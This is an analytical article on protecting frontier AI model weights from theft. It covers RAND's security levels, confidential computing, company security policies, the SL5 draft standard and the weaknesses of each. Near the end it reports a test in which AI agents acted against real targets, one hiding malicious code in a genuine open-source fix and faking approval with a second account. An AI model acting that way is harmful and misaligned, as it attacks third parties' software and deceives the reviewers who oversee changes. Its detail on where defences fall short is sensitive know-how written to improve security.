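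The calculation assumes that each person decides independently. Colleagues share a workplace, a screening process and often an outlook, so their decisions are probably somewhat linked. In the extreme case where either all 50 would steal or none would, the chance of a theft falls to 2%. The result also depends heavily on the starting figure. With 99.9% confidence in each person and independent decisions, the chance is only about 5%.

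The record so far suggests that 98% is too pessimistic, at least for the few years these models have existed. If 300 people had access and each were 98% trustworthy, a theft would be all but certain. Yet Nevo could name only two leaks of leading models: Meta's Llama and Miqu, a model from the French company Mistral that a customer's employee posted online in 2024. Neither company had guarded its model closely. Other thefts may have gone unnoticed, and the temptation grows with the value of the weights. The example is most useful for showing how quickly small doubts about each person add up.

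Companies need many people to work with their models, which makes it hard to cut the number with access to the weights. Some experts insisted on a limit in the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Nevo's answer was to let most employees use the weights only through a hardened interface, so that a dishonest one would have no file to copy.

### Keeping weights encrypted while in use

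A company can encrypt its weights on the disk and while they travel between machines, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt them to run the model. An intruder who is already inside can copy them then. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The weights arrive encrypted at a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the hardware that the rest of the machine and its administrators cannot access. Only this area holds the key, and it runs only code that the company has checked and signed. That code decrypts the weights, runs the model and sends out the answer. The hardware can also prove to an outsider which code it is running, which is called attestation.

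The experts disagreed about a lot, but Nevo and colleagues found "overwhelming" agreement on confidential computing, which would protect the weights when they are most exposed and looked feasible in the near term. Nevo expected it to need fairly little extra computing once the infrastructure existed. Homomorphic encryption, a mathematical method for computing on data without decrypting it, is far too slow for large models.

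Confidential computing wasn't ready for everyday use in mid-2024. Nvidia's H100, the first graphics processor to support it, had only recently come out. *Securing AI Model Weights* places confidential computing at SL4 and requires it to resist physical tampering, but Nvidia had not designed the H100 to do so. Nevo also warned against treating confidential computing as a complete solution. It doesn't protect against distillation or hardware that a supplier has sabotaged, and a company must still trust the people who sign the code.

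By early 2026 the hardware was much easier to get. Gekker and colleagues write that major cloud providers and chipmakers now offer trusted execution environments, and that Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Amazon and Anthropic, are working to bring confidential computing to the systems that serve customers. The experts they consulted ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security priorities, but it didn't make their list of the ten most cost-effective.

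Gekker and colleagues still call the gap between demonstrations and working systems "substantial". Companies struggle to manage encryption keys at scale. They also struggle to monitor systems and investigate break-ins when they can't look inside the protected area. The industry has no common format for attestation, so customers can't check chips from different makers in the same way. Most of the work so far covers running finished models, but training systems hold the same weights, along with earlier versions and the training data.

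## Who uses the levels, and how do AI companies measure up?

Anthropic names one of Nevo's levels in its main safety policy but doesn't promise to reach it. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, in force since July 2026, lists dangerous abilities that a model might gain. For each, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. "RAND SL4" appears only in the industry column. Anthropic recommends security roughly at that level for models that could replace the few specialists able to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. It says it can't commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally.

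Anthropic's own plans are looser. For the weapons models, it promises protections at least as strong as its current ones, which it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). For models that automate research, it promises "moonshot R&D for security", ambitious and possibly unconventional projects to keep out the best-resourced attackers in the world. That promise doesn't commit Anthropic to having this kind of security before it builds such a model.

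Anthropic does make some commitments that depend on its competitors. They are meant to keep it in line with the industry recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Anthropic also says it will delay development as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until it could make a strong case for safety along the lines of those recommendations. SL4 would then have some influence on Anthropic's decisions, but only while the company believed it had a significant lead.

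According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. It dropped this approach in February 2026, arguing that if careful companies stop while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

Even the recommended level, SL4, is lower than one might expect. Anthropic wants models that automate research to be safe from thieves backed by "top-tier states", but SL4 is meant to stop only those states' standard operations. Stopping their top-priority operations requires SL5, and a model that could automate AI research seems a likely target for such an operation.

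Google DeepMind made broader use of the levels in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework recommended SL2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. DeepMind said it was referring to the principles behind the levels, not RAND's lists of measures.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes attackers without using RAND's numbered levels. Companies that sign it agree to set a security goal that covers insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers they expect. The first two groups are close to RAND's OC3. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable models to give them adequate cybersecurity.

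### The December 2026 assessments

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify this. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) gives a fairly full account of the Financial Times report.

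Brianna Rosen, a former official at the US National Security Council who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. Faisal doesn't name the assessors. Nevo runs RAND's AI security centre, but that doesn't show he took part.

Anthropic's objection matters because outsiders can't easily check much of SL3, such as how many employees can read the weights or whether the insider threat programme would catch anyone. The assessors could have missed good defences as easily as bad ones, so the difference between "at" and "just below" SL3 shouldn't count for much.

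The broader finding is better supported, because Anthropic had already conceded it in its August *Risk Report* (2026). A post on the security blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), summarises the relevant appendix. Anthropic intends its ASL-3 protections to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who can link several new zero-days into one attack. It says that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the higher standard of protecting against those insiders and state attackers.

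The exclusion of insiders also matters for the rating, because a company that stopped every crime syndicate but not a capable employee would fall short of SL3. Whether Anthropic falls short for this reason depends on how it defines "sophisticated".

Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights. Two people must approve access, only approved programs can run, and administrators of its cloud systems must log in again every hour. It also limits how fast data can leave, which RAND's report emphasises at SL4. A company can therefore be ahead of its overall level in one respect and behind in another. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which, so readers can't tell how well the list describes what is in place.

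There is less public evidence about OpenAI. The newsletter attacksurfaceai, in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, judged the security of frontier companies in general to be "broadly equivalent" to SL3, which is slightly more favorable than Rosen's view. In September, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, had broken into OpenAI using Claude. Breaking into part of a company falls well short of stealing its weights, but an intelligence service would also be far more capable than three people at a small firm.

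Anthropic had its own lapse in April 2026. Contractors at companies that label its training data exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key that let them use several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. They didn't reach the weights. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to ai.rud.is, which means the access went undetected for nearly all of that time.

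Anthropic expects protecting model weights to get harder, because it is adding computers at several providers whose security varies and because it thinks models are improving faster than defences. It also argues that each legitimate or semi-legitimate route it closes, for instance by checking customers' identities or hindering distillation, makes stealing the weights more attractive. If so, success against the distillation campaigns that American agencies described in September would give attackers more reason to steal the weights.

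AI companies are responding in part by recruiting people who know how spies work. OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and should be required to.

### Can anyone reach SL5?

In 2024 RAND called SL5 "currently not possible", and its experts disagreed about what it would take to stop a state. Since then, a non-profit called the SL5 Task Force has tried to turn the level into something a company could build. In 2026 it published a first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues. The people thanked in the draft include OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA),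 and two people from Lahav's company, Irregular.

The task force doesn't expect companies to operate at SL5 yet. It wants them to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The first draft therefore focuses on things that take years, such as buildings and chips.

The design starts with a network that has no outside connections. Within it, the weights sit in smaller "weight enclaves", each inside a single building. An enclave holds as little software as possible, and staff must test and sign every program before it runs there. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to keep the weights in even if every other defence fails. Anything too large for that limit must travel on encrypted disks. The buildings follow the US government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence, including shielding against stray radio signals.

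This could make it impossible to train one model across several sites, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest, as a speculative example, that the sites could exchange updates once a day by disk. The main problem with this is delay, since machines that train a model together normally exchange updates every few seconds. The amount of data is less of a problem, because a courier who carries one terabyte a day delivers as much as a connection of about 93 megabits per second.

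The draft also depends on chips that nobody yet sells. The authors want an AI chip to protect the weights even when an attacker controls the computer around it, or when someone physically tampers with it. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and commercial chipmakers don't claim that their chips resist physical attacks. Chips also lack a defence against an attacker who combines several permitted operations to leak data that no single operation would reveal.

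It is also unclear whether a private company can vet its staff well enough. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of checks, with interviews of employees and their references at the top, and call this the strongest feasible private version of a government security clearance. They leave open whether a company would need the government's help, and whether anyone can reliably detect text that an attacker has planted in the training data, which has to enter the isolated network.

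One weakness of the plan to wait and then switch is that RAND's OC5 attackers spend years on an operation and may already have people or altered equipment inside a company. Six months of hard work might keep out new intruders without removing the old ones, and it would do nothing about weights already copied.

An isolated network suits a company that uses its best model mainly for its own research, the main case the draft is written for, but not one that sells answers over the internet. RAND's August 2026 design for secure inference data centres, which run finished models, relies on partitioning, one-way data links and formal verification. Partitioning divides a system into zones, so that an attacker who breaks into one still has to break into the next. A one-way link uses hardware that can carry data in only one direction, such as an optical cable with a transmitter at one end and only a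 receiver at the other. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification.

These techniques are strong but narrow. One-way links can separate incoming questions from outgoing answers, but a rival can still use the answers for distillation. A proof covers only the program and the assumptions behind it, so it doesn't protect against a bribed employee or a sabotaged chip. Proofs also take so much work that engineers generally reserve them for small, critical programs. A data centre built only to run models doesn't protect the weights while the company is training them elsewhere.

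Nobody serious seems to claim that any system can reliably stop a determined state. The task force, like RAND, describes SL5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" the worst attacks. Imperfect security is still useful because even the most capable states can run only a few OC5 operations a year. A state that uses one to steal a model has to give up another target, and many will decide against it. At SL3, a routine operation might be enough to steal the model.

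### Checklists, certificates and cost

A company with a long list of measures may be tempted to tick them off without asking whether a thief could still get in. In another area of safety, Anthropic had no filters against dangerous biology from May 2025 to April 2026 on the models it ran for outside companies that collect human feedback. About 50,000 people were working for those companies. ai.rud.is reports that the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic therefore didn't notice for eleven months, during which a manager could honestly have ticked the box for "filters".

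Anthropic has largely moved away from fixed levels in its own policy and now prefers that developers make a reasoned argument for safety. It admits that this creates a different problem, because developers may have very different ideas of a good argument. A company under commercial pressure can probably convince itself of a weak argument more easily than it can claim to have an isolated network that it doesn't have. Nevo's proposal to pay outside testers partly by success seems a better answer to the checklist problem than dropping the list, since the testers don't care which listed requirements the company has met.

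The levels also have no official certifier, so a company can't formally fail SL3. December's dispute is therefore hard to settle, because RAND judged from outside and Anthropic has published only part of what an outsider would need to check the result. The SL5 draft comes closer to an auditable standard, because Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as an addition to the US government's main catalogue of security controls, which many organisations already follow. But it lets a company's own chief security officer or site security manager approve its buildings, which is surprisingly lenient for a standard meant to resist the world's best spies.

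Rosen wants the companies to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control over suppliers and restrict employees' access. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, notes that these steps could slow the development of new models. This is a stronger reason for one company to hold back than for all of them to, since a company acting alone would slow down while its rivals moved ahead. A legal requirement of the kind Neuberger favours would slow American companies together, but it would not cover Chinese developers. Rosen also wants the government to share classified threat assessments and expertise, which would make it easier for companies to know what to defend against.

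### AI as the attacker

RAND categorizes attackers largely by their people, time and money, and the experts scored the categories in 2024. Since then, AI models have begun to attack real systems by themselves. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran one challenge 122 times with several models that had internet access but not their normal safeguards. In ten runs, models acted against real targets.

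ai.rud.is describes the most serious case, an attack through a supplier in which an agent hid malicious code inside a genuine fix for a piece of open-source software and used a second account to fake approval of the change. The agent had picked the wrong target, and the attempt was far cruder than the SolarWinds hack, but no human attacker directed the agent.

Much of the difference between RAND's lower categories of attacker is money and expertise, and an attacker with a model that hacks well might need less of both. The model still couldn't bribe an engineer in person or walk into a data centre.

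AI could also weaken the independent layers of defence, of which SL3 requires two, SL4 four and SL5 eight. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of knowing an exploitable flaw in any given layer. Two independent layers would then both fail 1% of the time. If a model that is good at finding flaws raised the chance for each layer to 50%, two layers would fail 25% of the time, four about 6% and eight about 0.4%. On these invented but not absurd figures, a criminal who could rarely get past SL3 would succeed in one attempt out of four.

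The top of the scale may be less solid too, because SL5 borrows from the methods used to protect top-secret material. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, said that an AI tool had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An official gave the Associated Press a milder version, in which Anthropic's Mythos found vulnerabilities during testing (*Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). The NSA declined to comment. Even the milder version suggests that copying the government's methods won't be enough alone.

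Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. More than 100 security experts and executives made a similar point that month, when they asked the US government to lift its restrictions on Anthropic's models. But Anthropic thinks defences are falling behind, and Nevo expects attackers to benefit first.

The framework's basic method still works, because each level is defined by the attackers it should stop. RAND could ask experts for new scores and move measures down the scale where the threat has grown. Some defences that the 2024 report reserved for SL4 might then belong at SL3. Until someone does this, a company that meets the 2024 list for SL3 can't assume it is safe from criminals in 2026.
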